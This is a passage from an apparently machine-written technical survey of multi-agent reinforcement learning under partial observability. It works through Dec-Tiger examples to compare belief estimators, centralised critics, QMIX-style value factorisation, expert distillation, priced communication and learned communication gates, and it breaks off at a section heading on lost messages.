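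The overconfident estimator's Brier score is almost as good as the correct one's. The log loss penalises the overconfident estimator more because it assigns a probability of only 0.03 to something that happens 15% of the time. An agent in Dec-Tiger that had this belief after one sound would open a door too soon, so the log loss is more useful here.

The squared error of a predicted state can be a misleading measure of how well a model has learned the belief. Even if a model samples states from the correct belief, a single sample has on average twice the squared error of the belief's mean. For example, if a hidden agent could be in either of two corridors, the mean may lie inside the wall between them, yet it has a lower squared error on average than a sample that places the agent in one of the corridors.

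The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of score. The Dec-Tiger model trained on random games would be perfectly calibrated on new random games, so testing only on those would miss that it gives 0.65 instead of 0.97 once the agents have learned to listen. An estimator should also be tested on games played by the final policies and, if its partners may change, by policies from other training runs. In a team, the test should cover predictions of teammates' actions as well as of the state.

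An agent can score well without using its belief properly. One check is to find pairs of different histories that lead to the same belief and see whether the agent acts the same way after both. *Belief-State Engine* planned this test, but its 40 tiger games were too short to contain any suitable pairs.

Another check is to scramble the beliefs by giving each agent a belief from a different, randomly chosen game at the same step, while leaving the trained policy unchanged. If the return hardly changes, the policy is either ignoring the belief or getting the same information elsewhere, such as from its own memory. In three-step Dec-Tiger, the best policy without communication chooses its last action entirely from the belief. Scrambling the belief at that step would cut the average return from 5.19 to about −53.5, because the agents would open doors just as often but without regard to where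 the tiger was.

If scrambling the learned belief causes a large drop in return, the policy relies on that belief, though the belief may still be biased. A scrambled belief may also contradict the agent's current observation, and this unfamiliar combination could cause part of the drop. In a task small enough to calculate the exact belief, the tester can instead replace the learned belief with the correct one and retrain the policy. The increase in return is an estimate of how much return is lost to the estimator's errors.

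## Training with full information, acting with partial information

Developers often train belief models on true states that the agents won't see in use. They can use the same information to teach the agents how to act. One reason to do so is that agents learning separately, each from its own history and the team's reward, face a problem that a single learner doesn't.

### Learning while teammates change

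Maisonhaute and colleagues define a stationary environment as one whose transition and reward functions stay the same over time. An action taken in a given state then always has the same expected reward, so past experience remains reliable. But each agent's teammates are part of its environment. When they learn, the environment becomes non-stationary, even if the rules of the task don't change.

Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened twice, and agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left both times. If it now opens the right-hand door, the average reward depends on what agent 2 has learned so far:

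- −25.5 if agent 2 still picks one of its three actions at random
- 5.7 if agent 2 has learned only to listen
- 11.1 if agent 2 has learned to open a door after two agreeing sounds

Agent 1 has the same history and takes the same action in all three cases. If it stores one value for that combination, the value goes out of date whenever agent 2 improves.

An agent may also be unable to tell from its local history why an action went badly. Suppose two robots must push a heavy box together. If one pushes and the box doesn't move, the box may be jammed, or the other robot may not have pushed. A robot that often pushes alone early in training may learn to stop pushing, and its teammate's later attempts will then fail too.

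### Exploration in a shared network

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) studied what happens when 900 agents explore at once. The agents sit on a 30×30 grid and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours at every step. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 1 + D and the cooperator earns −D, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. All agents share one value network, whose only inputs are an agent's own last action and its neighbours' last actions.

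Weng and Lee varied the amount of randomness in training and averaged over 30 runs per setting. Each run had 95,000 training steps, in which the agents' choices gradually became less random, and 5,000 test steps without learning. The more the agents had explored in training, the less they cooperated in the test, and the smaller the D at which cooperation fell below 55%. The test always used the same low level of randomness, so the difference came from what the network had learned. The network's values stayed bounded, but the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero.

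Four cooperating neighbours might mean stable cooperation early in training but a chance fluctuation among defectors later, and the network's original inputs don't distinguish the two. Weng and Lee therefore added two inputs, the current level of exploration and the progress of training. With both, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. With only the exploration level added, cooperation fell below that of the original network when exploration was high.

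They also tried ten networks, each shared by 90 randomly chosen agents, and report that this helped, but the evidence for that is weaker. The value of D at which cooperation collapsed partly recovered at high exploration, but they had to define collapse as cooperation falling below 15% instead of 55%, because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with.

The agents in this study have separate rewards, so the results may not carry over to a team. Weng and Lee argue that incentives can't explain the collapse, since the payoffs stayed fixed while exploration varied. But a neighbour that acts at random won't reciprocate cooperation, so heavy exploration also makes defecting more attractive. A shared reward would remove that incentive to defect, but not the problem of changing teammates.

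### What the trainer uses and what the agents keep

Centralised training, decentralised execution addresses non-stationarity by letting the trainer use information from the whole team. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that the term has no formal definition and applies it to any method whose training uses something the agents will later lack. The usual procedure is:

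1. The agents play many games in a simulator, each choosing actions from its own history.
2. The trainer records every agent's observations and actions, the team's rewards and often the true state.
3. From these records, the trainer estimates how good each joint action was.
4. It uses the estimates to adjust each agent's network, which still receives only that agent's history.
5. When training ends, the trainer discards everything that needs the team's combined information, and each agent keeps its own network.

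| Method | Extra information in training | Discarded afterwards | Kept by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised critic, as in MAPPO | All histories, often the state | The critic | A policy network |
| Value factorisation, as in QMIX | All histories and the state | The network that combines the agents' values | A value network |
| Shared network, as in IPPO | Every agent's experience | The critic | A copy of the policy network |

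Centralised training is similar to computing both Dec-Tiger policies before the game, except that the planner had a known model. The planner's best three-step return was 5.19, and centralised training can't beat that. To reach 13.02, the agents must share the sounds they hear during the game.

### Centralised critics

A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights of a policy network in the direction that raises the expected return. With a centralised critic, the update direction for agent i is

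E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

Here h is the joint history, a is the joint action, and πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that agent i's policy gives to its own action. The gradient ∇ log πᵢ points towards weights that make that action more likely, and the critic's estimate Q(h, a) scales the step. The critic learns by moving Q(h, a) towards r + γ Q(h′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the agents' next joint action.

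Most methods subtract a baseline from Q, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The method COMA uses the baseline to isolate one agent's contribution. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages over what agent i might have done instead:

Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(h, ⟨aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ⟩)

where the sum runs over agent i's actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions. Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger have heard the tiger twice on the left, and both open the right-hand door on the last step. The value is 19.9. With agent 2's action unchanged, agent 1 would have earned the team 8.9 by listening and −100 by opening the left-hand door. If agent 1's policy currently gives each action a probability of one third, the baseline is −23.7 and the advantage of the action it took is 43.7.

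MAPPO uses a simpler baseline, the value of the joint history, and limits how far one update can change the policy. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, MAPPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making an action with positive advantage more than 1.2 times as likely does not increase the objective any further. IPPO is the same except that its critic receives one agent's history instead of everyone's.

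### Does the centralised critic help?

Researchers long assumed that a centralised critic would improve coordination. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, if the critics are accurate, a centralised critic and a local one give the same update on average. The local critic's value is

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

which already averages over what the teammates may have seen and done. The centralised critic keeps those cases apart, but agent i's policy can't respond to them, so the policy update averages over them anyway.

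The Climb Game shows the effect. Two agents each pick one of three actions, with these team rewards:

| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 acts at random, agent 1 earns −6.3 on average with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. Agent 2 also does best with C when agent 1 acts at random. A centralised critic represents the reward of 11 exactly, but the updates still favour C. In 50 runs per method, both agents settled on C with either type of critic, for a reward of 5.

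A centralised critic also makes individual updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues describe a game in which each agent sees a random bit and has to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guess correctly, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A local critic always gives 0, which is correct for an agent that can only guess. The centralised critic gives 10, −10 or 0 depending on bits the agent can't see, and these values have a variance of 50.

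Critics are inaccurate in practice, which gives a centralised critic an advantage. A local critic has to average over teammates' behaviour, so its estimates become outdated whenever that behaviour changes. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between errors in the critic and noise in the policy updates.

In their experiments, centralised and local critics performed similarly on most tasks. When results differed, local critics often had the advantage. In a version of Dec-Tiger that ends when a door opens, agents with a centralised critic learned to open an agreed door on the first step, which earns −15 on average, and agents with local critics did better. In a game where agents must catch a moving target together, enlarging the grid from 6×6 to 12×12 hurt agents with centralised critics more than those with local critics.

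Amato likewise reports that MAPPO and IPPO usually perform about equally well. The 2026 Hanabi tests by Chirra and colleagues are consistent with this, since IPPO averaged 24.53 out of 25 points when playing with copies of itself. But IPPO agents share a network, so IPPO's success doesn't show that agents could learn as well without any central training.

### Value factorisation and QMIX

Value factorisation trains one value function for the team and builds it from a separate function for each agent. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up:

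Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network f, which can also take the state s as input:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The inequality, called the monotonicity condition, means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. QMIX enforces it by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. A second network generates these weights from the state. If each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot. Training can therefore find the team's best next joint action by searching each agent's actions separately, without comparing all the joint actions. It then moves Q_tot towards the reward plus the discounted Q_tot of that next joint action.

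The condition also restricts what QMIX can represent. It requires each agent to have one ranking of its actions that holds whatever its teammates do at the same moment. Dec-Tiger breaks this rule even if both agents know that the tiger is on the left:

| | Agent 2 opens right | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 opens right** | 20 | 9 | −100 |
| **Agent 1 listens** | 9 | −2 | −101 |
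| **Agent 1 opens left** | −100 | −101 | −50 |

Agent 1 does better by listening than by opening the left-hand door if agent 2 opens the right-hand door, but worse if agent 2 opens the left-hand door. No choice of Q₁ can be higher for listening than for opening the left-hand door in one column and lower in another.

This need not lead to a bad decision. If training weights all nine cells equally, the monotonic function with the smallest squared error assigns the correct values to the four cells where neither agent opens the tiger's door and −90.4 to the other five, so the agents still open the treasure door together.

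For some payoff tables, the best monotonic fit ranks the wrong joint action first. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) tests learning methods on a game with three actions, in which two agents earn 12 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The best monotonic fit still ranks (A, A) first in this game. But if the reward for (A, A) were 6 instead of 12, the best fit would value it at −8.4 and every pair without A at 0, so the agents would avoid the best joint action. According to *Weighted QMIX* (2020), such failures come from the monotonicity condition itself and remain even with unlimited computing and complete exploration. Its method gives less weight in training to joint actions that appear poor, so that the function fits the promising ones more accurately.

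A later method, QPLEX, can in principle represent any joint value function for which the agents' separate best actions form the team's best joint action. The joint values at the last step of three-step Dec-Tiger don't meet this condition. Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger twice on the left. If agent 2 has too, the best joint action is for both to open the right-hand door. If agent 2 has heard it twice on the right, the observations cancel out and both should listen. Agent 1 has the same history in both cases, so it can't choose the right action in each from its own values. If the joint values could be factorised exactly, the agents could act as well as a team that pools its observations, but they lack the information to do so.

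### Copying a teacher that sees the state

Expert distillation is a more direct approach when the state is available during training. It first trains a teacher that sees the state, which is a much easier problem, and then trains each agent to copy the teacher's actions using only its own history.

In Dec-Tiger, the teacher opens the treasure door at once and earns 60 over three steps. Its students can't tell which door that is. With a standard measure of how closely they match the teacher, the best copy is its average behaviour:

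π(a | h) = Σₛ b(s) π*(a | s)

where π* is the teacher's policy and b is the belief given history h. Before the first sound, b is 0.5 for each side, so each student picks a door at random, just as agents do when they act on a single sampled state. The team again averages −57.5, from finding the treasure together, finding the tiger together and opening different doors:

¼ × 20 + ¼ × (−50) + ½ × (−100) = −57.5

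If the students shared one coin toss, they would avoid the collisions, but the team would still average −15, which is worse than the −2 for listening. The students never learn to listen, because the teacher has no need to. Opening a door resets the tiger and makes the next sound uninformative, so the students know no more at the second step than at the first, and they earn −172.5 on average over three steps.

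In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that copying can fail even with infinite training data. Their example has one step, two states, two observations and two actions. Like Liu and Zhang, they measure how informative observations are by γ, which here is not the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the copy can fall short of the best policy by almost (1 − γ)/4. For γ = 0.7, the value in Dec-Tiger while both agents listen, that is 0.075. The bound is zero at γ = 1, when each observation identifies the state.

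Copying the teacher works if the agent's history always identifies the state exactly, even if its latest observation doesn't. This is true of a robot that knows where it started and whose moves never fail. Cai and colleagues train a teacher and, separately, a decoder that infers the new state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The student runs the decoder at every step and does what the teacher would do in the decoded state. If the decoder errs in at most a fraction ε of games, the student's return is at most hε below the teacher's, where h is the horizon.

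With access to the state in training, the amount of data needed to learn the decoder grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas without it, the amount can grow exponentially with the number of recent steps needed to identify the state. Distillation had the highest average reward of four methods on each of eight tiny single-agent problems that met the condition, though often by a small margin.

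In a team, each agent must be able to identify the state from its own information. Cai and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is still PSPACE-hard when the state can be identified only from the agents' combined histories. The robot fleet in which each robot knows only its own position therefore does not meet this condition.

### Critics that receive only the state

Even without imitating a fully informed policy, training can still miss the value of gathering information. COMA and MADDPG, two early methods, popularised critics that take the state as input but not the agents' histories. States are shorter than histories and easier to learn from, but the agents' policies depend on their histories, and a state-only critic can't represent how those histories affect expected return.

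Lyu and colleagues show this in the version of Dec-Tiger that ends when a door opens. Both agents listen twice, and each then opens the door that its own sounds favour, choosing at random if they disagree. This policy loses 4 by listening and earns −12.175 on average from opening doors. The critic has to estimate the return if both agents listen now and then follow the policy:

| Joint history | Correct value | State-only critic |
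|---|---|---|
| No sounds yet | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| Both agents have heard the tiger twice on the left | 17.93 | −18.175 |

(Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for the second correct value, which leaves out the 2 that the team loses by listening again.)

The state-only critic assigns the same value to both tiger positions because the position is its only input and the two positions are equivalent. Two thirds of the agents' joint actions are listening, and the critic's input doesn't include how many times they have already listened. It therefore values the game as if each round of listening had a two-thirds chance of leading to another. Under that assumption, the agents listen for three rounds on average, for a reward of −6. Adding the expected reward of −12.175 for opening the doors gives −18.175.

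The error affects what the agents learn. Ignoring the discount factor, a common estimate of an action's advantage is r + V(s′) − V(s). Listening doesn't move the tiger, so V(s′) equals V(s) and the estimated advantage of listening is always −2, however useful the sound was. Amato concludes that agents trained this way would open a door and risk a bad outcome.

The remedy is to give the critic both the joint history and the state. Its values average out correctly:

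Q(h, a) = E[ Q(h, s, a) | h ]

so the policy updates are correct on average. They are also noisier, because the critic's value now varies with a state that the agents can't see. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with accurate critics, the noise is at least as great as with joint histories alone, which in turn is at least as noisy as with local histories. They still recommend the combination, because including the state often makes the critic easier to train. In a predator-and-prey game, it did better than either the state or the histories alone.

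State-only critics did well in many StarCraft battles, where agents seldom need to remember much. The bias even seems to have helped in one box-pushing game, where agents with a state-only critic learned to push the box to a distant target worth 100, while agents with other critics pushed it to a nearer one worth 10. Amato explains that QMIX's mixing network can use the state without causing this bias because the agents choose actions from values based on their own histories.

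Cai and colleagues use a learned belief to improve on the ordinary history-and-state critic. Their single-agent method averages the critic's values over the belief before it updates the policy:

π_new(a | h) ∝ π_old(a | h) exp( η Σₛ b(s) Q(h, s, a) )

where η sets the size of the update. To keep the number of histories manageable, h covers only the last L steps. When observations are informative enough, the method needs a polynomial amount of data, whereas the ordinary version needs more than that under standard assumptions about computational hardness. Errors in the belief lower the return by an amount that grows with the square of the horizon.

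For several agents, the guarantee has the same limits as Liu and Zhang's: it promises only an approximate equilibrium and excludes standard Dec-Tiger.

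## What to communicate, and when to stay silent

Exchanging information during a task can raise a team's return, but it takes bandwidth, energy or time, so the team has to decide which messages are worth sending. The value of a message is

value = expected return with the message − expected return without it − price of the message

Both returns are calculated assuming that the agents make the best use of what they know. A message that wouldn't change anyone's actions therefore has no value, however informative it is.

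### What an exchange is worth in Dec-Tiger

Suppose the agents in three-step Dec-Tiger can communicate once, just before the last step. They listen twice, tell each other what they heard, and choose their last actions using all four sounds. This raises the return from 5.19 to 13.02, the pooled-observation value, so the gain is 7.82 minus any penalty for communicating. Another exchange after the first round of listening would add nothing, because agents that pool their sounds listen a second time whatever they heard first.

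The reports can be very short because only the number of sounds from each side matters. After two rounds of listening, an agent needs just three messages: "two lefts", "one of each" or "two rights". The saving grows with each round. After ten rounds, an agent could have heard any of 1,024 sequences, but it would need only 11 different messages.

If the agents exchange reports one step earlier, after only the first round, each agent's second sound stays private and the return is 8.82. Before any communication penalty, this earlier exchange adds 3.62 to the return, less than half of what the later one adds.

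A report from one agent provides most of the benefit of reports from both. If only agent 1 reports before the last step, the return is 10.27. When agent 1's two sounds agree, both agents act on them, even if agent 2 has heard the opposite. Agent 1's report adds 5.08 to the return, and a report from agent 2 would add another 2.74. If each report reduces the return by 4, only one agent should report.

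Silence can also carry information if the agents agree beforehand on what it means. Suppose they agree to open the right-hand door after listening twice, unless at least one of them has heard the tiger on the right both times. An agent that has heard this calls for an exchange, and both then choose their actions using all four sounds. This rule does worse than a routine exchange only when each agent has heard one sound from each side, because they then open a door when they should listen. This happens in 6.5% of games and lowers the return in those games by 13 on average. The return before charges is 12.17, and the agents need an exchange in only 48% of games.

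The table compares four plans, with one price covering both agents' reports:

| When the agents exchange reports | Free | Price 1 | Price 4 | Price 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| After each round of listening | 13.02 | 11.02 | 5.02 | −2.98 |
| Once, before the last step | 13.02 | 12.02 | 9.02 | 5.02 |
| Only if an agent has heard two rights | 12.17 | 11.69 | 10.24 | 8.30 |

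With a communication penalty of 8, a routine exchange is no longer worthwhile, but the team still gains by communicating only when an agent has heard two rights. This rule is better than never communicating until the penalty reaches about 14.4.

### Priced messages in larger tasks

Goldman and Zilberstein extend the Dec-POMDP with a set of messages that agents can send, each with a penalty, while silence has none. Each agent needs one policy for its actions and another for its messages. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the agents' combined observations identify the state and every message has the same penalty, no language is better than sending the observations themselves. If the penalties differ, a shorter message may be better. For example, a robot might send only one of its two coordinates, or its distance from a landmark both robots know.

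Adding priced messages doesn't make the worst case any easier to solve, and finding the best joint policy is still NEXP-complete in general. In smaller problems, planners can compute exactly how much communication is worthwhile. *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* gives the following costs for two agents that decide at each step whether to share information, where lower is better (*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (2021)):

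| Price per exchange | Best plan | Never communicating | Always communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

Up to a penalty of 4 per exchange, each extra unit adds about 2.6 to the total penalty under the best plan and about 10.3 under constant communication. The best plan therefore makes about a quarter as many exchanges, with later ones weighted less by the discount factor. Excluding message penalties, it performs exactly as well as constant communication, so the other three-quarters of the exchanges were useless. At a penalty of 8, even the useful exchanges lose more reward than they gain.

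A larger penalty for sending a message can also be a reason to wait before sending it. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) calculates when two robots that are trying to meet should tell each other where they are, so that they can choose a new meeting place. In one setting, robots that start 5 squares apart should communicate at step 4 if the penalty is 1, and at step 9 if it is 10. With a penalty of 10, robots that start 12 squares apart should wait until step 16.

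An agent that must decide during the task whether to communicate faces a harder calculation. In Carlin and Zilberstein's *Myopic and Non-myopic Communication under Partial Observability* (2009), each agent compares the expected reward with and without communication, which requires considering what its teammates may have seen and may believe. Becker, Carlin and colleagues note in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (2009) that the exact value of communication is intractable to compute, and that the standard shortcut is to assume that the agents can communicate now or not at all.

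This shortcut can make agents communicate too often. Suppose each exchange in three-step Dec-Tiger reduces the return by 2. After the first round of listening, an exchange appears to be worth 3.62 − 2 = 1.62, so the agents communicate. After the second round, another exchange would raise the return from 8.82 to 13.02 before deductions, so they communicate again and end up with 13.02 − 4 = 9.02. If they had waited until the second round, they would have communicated only once and ended up with 13.02 − 2 = 11.02.

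### Combining beliefs without counting evidence twice

Agents can send beliefs instead of observations, but the receiver then has to combine them correctly. With two possible states, the easiest way is to use log-odds, ℓ = log(b / (1 − b)), which are 0 for a belief of 0.5 and grow with confidence. If two agents start from the same prior belief and their observations are independent given the state, then

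ℓ_joint = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ − ℓ₀

where ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the prior. In Dec-Tiger, ℓ₀ is 0 and each sound adds or subtracts 1.73. An agent that has heard two lefts has log-odds of 3.47, or a belief of 97%. Two such agents together have 6.94, or 99.9%.

Subtracting ℓ₀ matters when the prior isn't even. If both agents start out 90% sure of "left" and hear nothing, adding their log-odds without the correction gives 98.8%, although neither has learned anything. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026) multiplies the agents' beliefs and rescales the result, which leaves out this correction. In its tests, a team using the combined beliefs usually did about as well as one that pooled its observations, but did somewhat worse in a few tasks, such as one where two robots with unknown starting positions have to meet on a small grid (5.3 against 5.8).

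An agent can also count its own evidence twice when another agent sends it back. Suppose agent 1 has heard two sounds from the left, and agent 2 has heard one from each side. Agent 1 sends its belief of 97%, and agent 2 correctly adopts it. If agent 2 then sends 97% back and agent 1 treats this as independent evidence, agent 1 becomes 99.9% sure. But together they have heard only two more sounds from the left than from the right, so the chance of error is still 3%, about thirty times what agent 1 now believes. In a larger team, the same double counting can happen when one agent's report reaches another by two routes.

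Agents can avoid counting the same evidence twice by labelling each observation with who made it and when, so that a receiver can ignore repeats. They can also subtract what a teammate sent them before replying to that teammate, although this doesn't help if the evidence returns through a third agent. Both methods require bookkeeping that grows with the size of the network.

Averaging log-odds instead of adding them is simpler. Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, use this approach for agents that can talk only to their neighbours in a network. Each agent k repeats two operations:

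1. It updates its belief μₖ with its own new observation ξₖ, using ψₖ(s) ∝ Lₖ(ξₖ | s) μₖ(s)^(1−σ). Here Lₖ is the probability of the observation in state s, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old evidence fade.
2. It combines its neighbours' results with its own, using μₖ(s) ∝ Πⱼ ψⱼ(s)^cⱼₖ. The weights cⱼₖ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of log-beliefs.

If two agents are both 97% sure and average their log-odds, the result is also 97%, so hearing the same evidence repeated can't make them more confident. But averaging understates independent evidence. If one agent in Dec-Tiger has heard the tiger on the left twice and the other has heard it once on each side, an equal average gives an 85% probability that the tiger is on the left, instead of the correct 97%.

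Zhaikhan and colleagues' agents use only the most probable state and treat it as certain while learning their policies, which reduces the harm from underconfidence. If the state changes with a small probability of order ε per step and σ is chosen to suit ε, the long-run probability of picking the wrong state is at most of order ε log(1/ε). The proof assumes that at least one agent can distinguish any two states and each agent knows the probabilities of its observations.

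The test task was a row of pistons that push a ball to the left, where each piston can detect the ball only when it is nearby. The estimated position was usually correct but lagged briefly after the ball moved. The team's rewards stayed close to those of a team that saw the ball, and the gap was smaller when the ball moved less often. The method would work poorly on Dec-Tiger, because agents that treat an estimated state as certain never choose to listen.

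### Learned messages and learned silence

In most MARL systems that communicate, neural networks learn what to send. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, describes several earlier designs. In CommNet, from 2016, every agent has a recurrent network and broadcasts its memory h at every step. Agent j receives the average from its J − 1 teammates:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over the teammates k

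Each agent adds the average of its teammates' messages, after a learned transformation, to its next input. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, training can work backward from the receiver's results to improve the sender's messages. But averaging dilutes each message. In a team of ten, an agent that has found the target contributes only a ninth of what each teammate receives, and nothing in the average identifies the sender.

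IC3Net, from 2019, adds a communication gate, a small network that outputs 1 to send and 0 to stay silent. The average becomes (1 / (J − 1)) Σ gₖ hₖ. Because the gate makes a yes-or-no choice, IC3Net trains it with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes a choice more likely if a high return followed it. The return also depends on everything else that happened in the game, so it is a noisy signal of whether speaking helped. IC3Net also gives each agent its own reward, which lets agents learn to withhold information from rivals. In a competitive hunting game, predators learned to stop communicating once they had reached the prey.

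TarMAC, also from 2019, uses attention, a learned weighting that lets agents direct messages to particular teammates. *RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) reported nearly optimal returns with messages of only a few bits. Dec-Tiger illustrates why so few bits can be enough, since two bits can encode the three reports that raise the return to 13.02.

### A gate that compares beliefs

Kaman replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's network turns its memory into a belief b, a set of eight probabilities. Agent i sends its memory to agent j if their beliefs at the previous step differed by more than a threshold ε:

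gᵢⱼ = 1 if KL(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) > ε, and 0 otherwise

The eight categories have no fixed meaning. Training shapes them only through the reward, so they need not correspond to states of the environment.

The main test is a hunting game in which predators that can see only the adjacent cells search for stationary prey. Five predators have 40 steps on a 10×10 grid, and ten have 80 steps on a 20×20 grid. The results for IC3Net and the belief gate are averages over five training runs:

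| Method | 10×10: steps | 10×10: success | 20×20: steps | 20×20: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 39.98 | 0% | 80.00 | 0% |
| CommNet | 37.19 | 18% | 80.00 | 0% |
| IC3Net | 27.22 | 88.6% | 75.31 | 31% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.1 | 27.67 | 86.4% | 75.49 | 28% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.3 | 27.26 | 84.7% | 74.21 | 35% |
| Belief gate, ε = 0.5 | 28.13 | 87.4% | 73.84 | 42% |
| Belief gate, ε = 1.0 | 28.73 | 86.9% | 75.60 | 35% |

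The belief gate with ε = 0.5 did better than IC3Net on the large grid but worse on the small one. Kaman suggests that comparing beliefs helps more when agents see less of the environment. The evidence for this is modest. On the large grid, the two methods differ by about two and a half standard errors in success and about one and a half in steps. Kaman also chose the best of four thresholds using the same runs. Kaman couldn't reproduce the 52.4 steps that IC3Net's original paper reported on this task, so the belief gate's 73.84 steps are an improvement only on a much weaker version of IC3Net.

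IC3Net communicated least of all the gated methods on the large grid, so staying silent more often doesn't explain the advantage there. With ε = 0.5, the belief gate was open about 38% of the time. These tests didn't penalize methods for sending more messages.

In a third task, three agents spread out to cover three landmarks. IC3Net averaged −230.06, and the belief gate averaged −218.32 with ε = 1.0. The gate never closed at any threshold, so silence can't explain this gain. Kaman credits the extra belief layer with improving what the network learns. But with the gate always open, the threshold doesn't affect what the agents do, and the method averaged −237.53 with ε = 0.5. The 19-point difference between the two thresholds is larger than the 12-point gain over IC3Net.

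A more basic problem with the rule is that agent i can't compare its belief with agent j's unless agent j sends it. Using beliefs from the previous step avoids a circular calculation, but the agents still have to send those beliefs. The gate could still save some bandwidth, because eight probabilities take much less to send than the network's 128-number memory. In Dec-Tiger it would save none, since an agent's belief about the tiger already contains everything its teammate needs.

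Kaman's description also contradicts the formula. All beliefs start out equal, so their divergence is zero and, under the formula, the gate should be shut at the first step. But Kaman writes that all agents communicate at that step because the divergence is zero, and that the gate starts blocking messages as beliefs diverge. The measured communication rates generally fell as the threshold rose, which fits the formula better than the description.

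Agents shouldn't use disagreement to measure a message's value, even if they can see each other's beliefs. KL divergence, one measure of disagreement, depends on the order of the two beliefs. Suppose agent 1 in Dec-Tiger has heard the tiger on the left twice, and agent 2 has heard it once on each side. The divergence is 0.56 from agent 1 to agent 2 and 1.07 in the other direction. If each agent sends a message when the divergence from its own belief to the other's exceeds 1, agent 2 would send one and agent 1 would stay silent, although only agent 1's observations indicate which door to open.

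### Suggesting actions instead of reporting observations

People often say "let's go there" without listing their reasons. Asmar and Kochenderfer give agents a similar way to communicate. Each agent works out what the whole team should do if its own observations were the only ones available, and sends that joint action as a suggestion. One agent acts as coordinator:

1. It keeps a list of the beliefs that each teammate might hold, given the observations the teammate could have received.
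2. When a suggestion arrives, it removes every belief that would have led the teammate to suggest something else.
3. It combines its own belief with the most likely remaining ones.
4. It looks up the best joint action for the combined belief, in a plan made for a team that pools its observations, and tells everyone to carry it out.

This uses the same reasoning as inferring a teammate's knowledge from its ordinary actions, but a suggestion doesn't commit anyone to a risky move. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on a 50-step Dec-Tiger with a discount factor of 0.9, so the returns aren't comparable with those for three steps:

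| How the team acts | Average return |
|---|---|
| Each agent acts as if it controlled both, with no messages | −68.1 |
| Best published plan without communication | 13.5 |
| One agent directs both, using only its own sounds | 34.3 |
| The agents exchange suggestions | 58.5 |
| The agents pool all their sounds | 59.5 |

When one agent gives orders, the return rises from 13.5 to 34.3, even though that agent learns nothing from its teammate. The gain comes from stopping the agents from taking different actions. Suggestions raise the return by another 24 by conveying what the other agent has heard.

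Suggestions work well here because they usually reveal the latest sound an agent heard. An agent choosing actions for both would open a door after one sound, since the discount factor makes waiting less attractive and opening together with an 85% chance of being right earns 9.5 on average. The coordinator can therefore infer from "Both open the right-hand door" that the agent heard the tiger on the left. But an agent that has already heard the tiger on the left twice makes the same suggestion whatever it hears next, so that suggestion doesn't reveal the new sound.

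Other tasks need more detailed messages. In a version of a Mars rover task where the starting state is unknown, a team earned 19.8 when agents shared suggestions and 23.9 when they pooled observations. Several beliefs could lead to the same suggestion, and the team recovered the 23.9 when agents also indicated which part of their plan the suggestion came from. In some of the original test problems, one agent directing the team with only its own observations did as well as a team that pooled everything, so results on those problems can't show whether a method is good at sharing information.

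The method requires the coordinator to know its teammates' policies, and it assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that they always arrive. The table gives an idea of what can happen when uncoordinated agents plan as if they were coordinated. They earn −68.1, far less than the 13.5 they could earn with a plan designed for no communication.

### Lost messages, delays and intermittent contact

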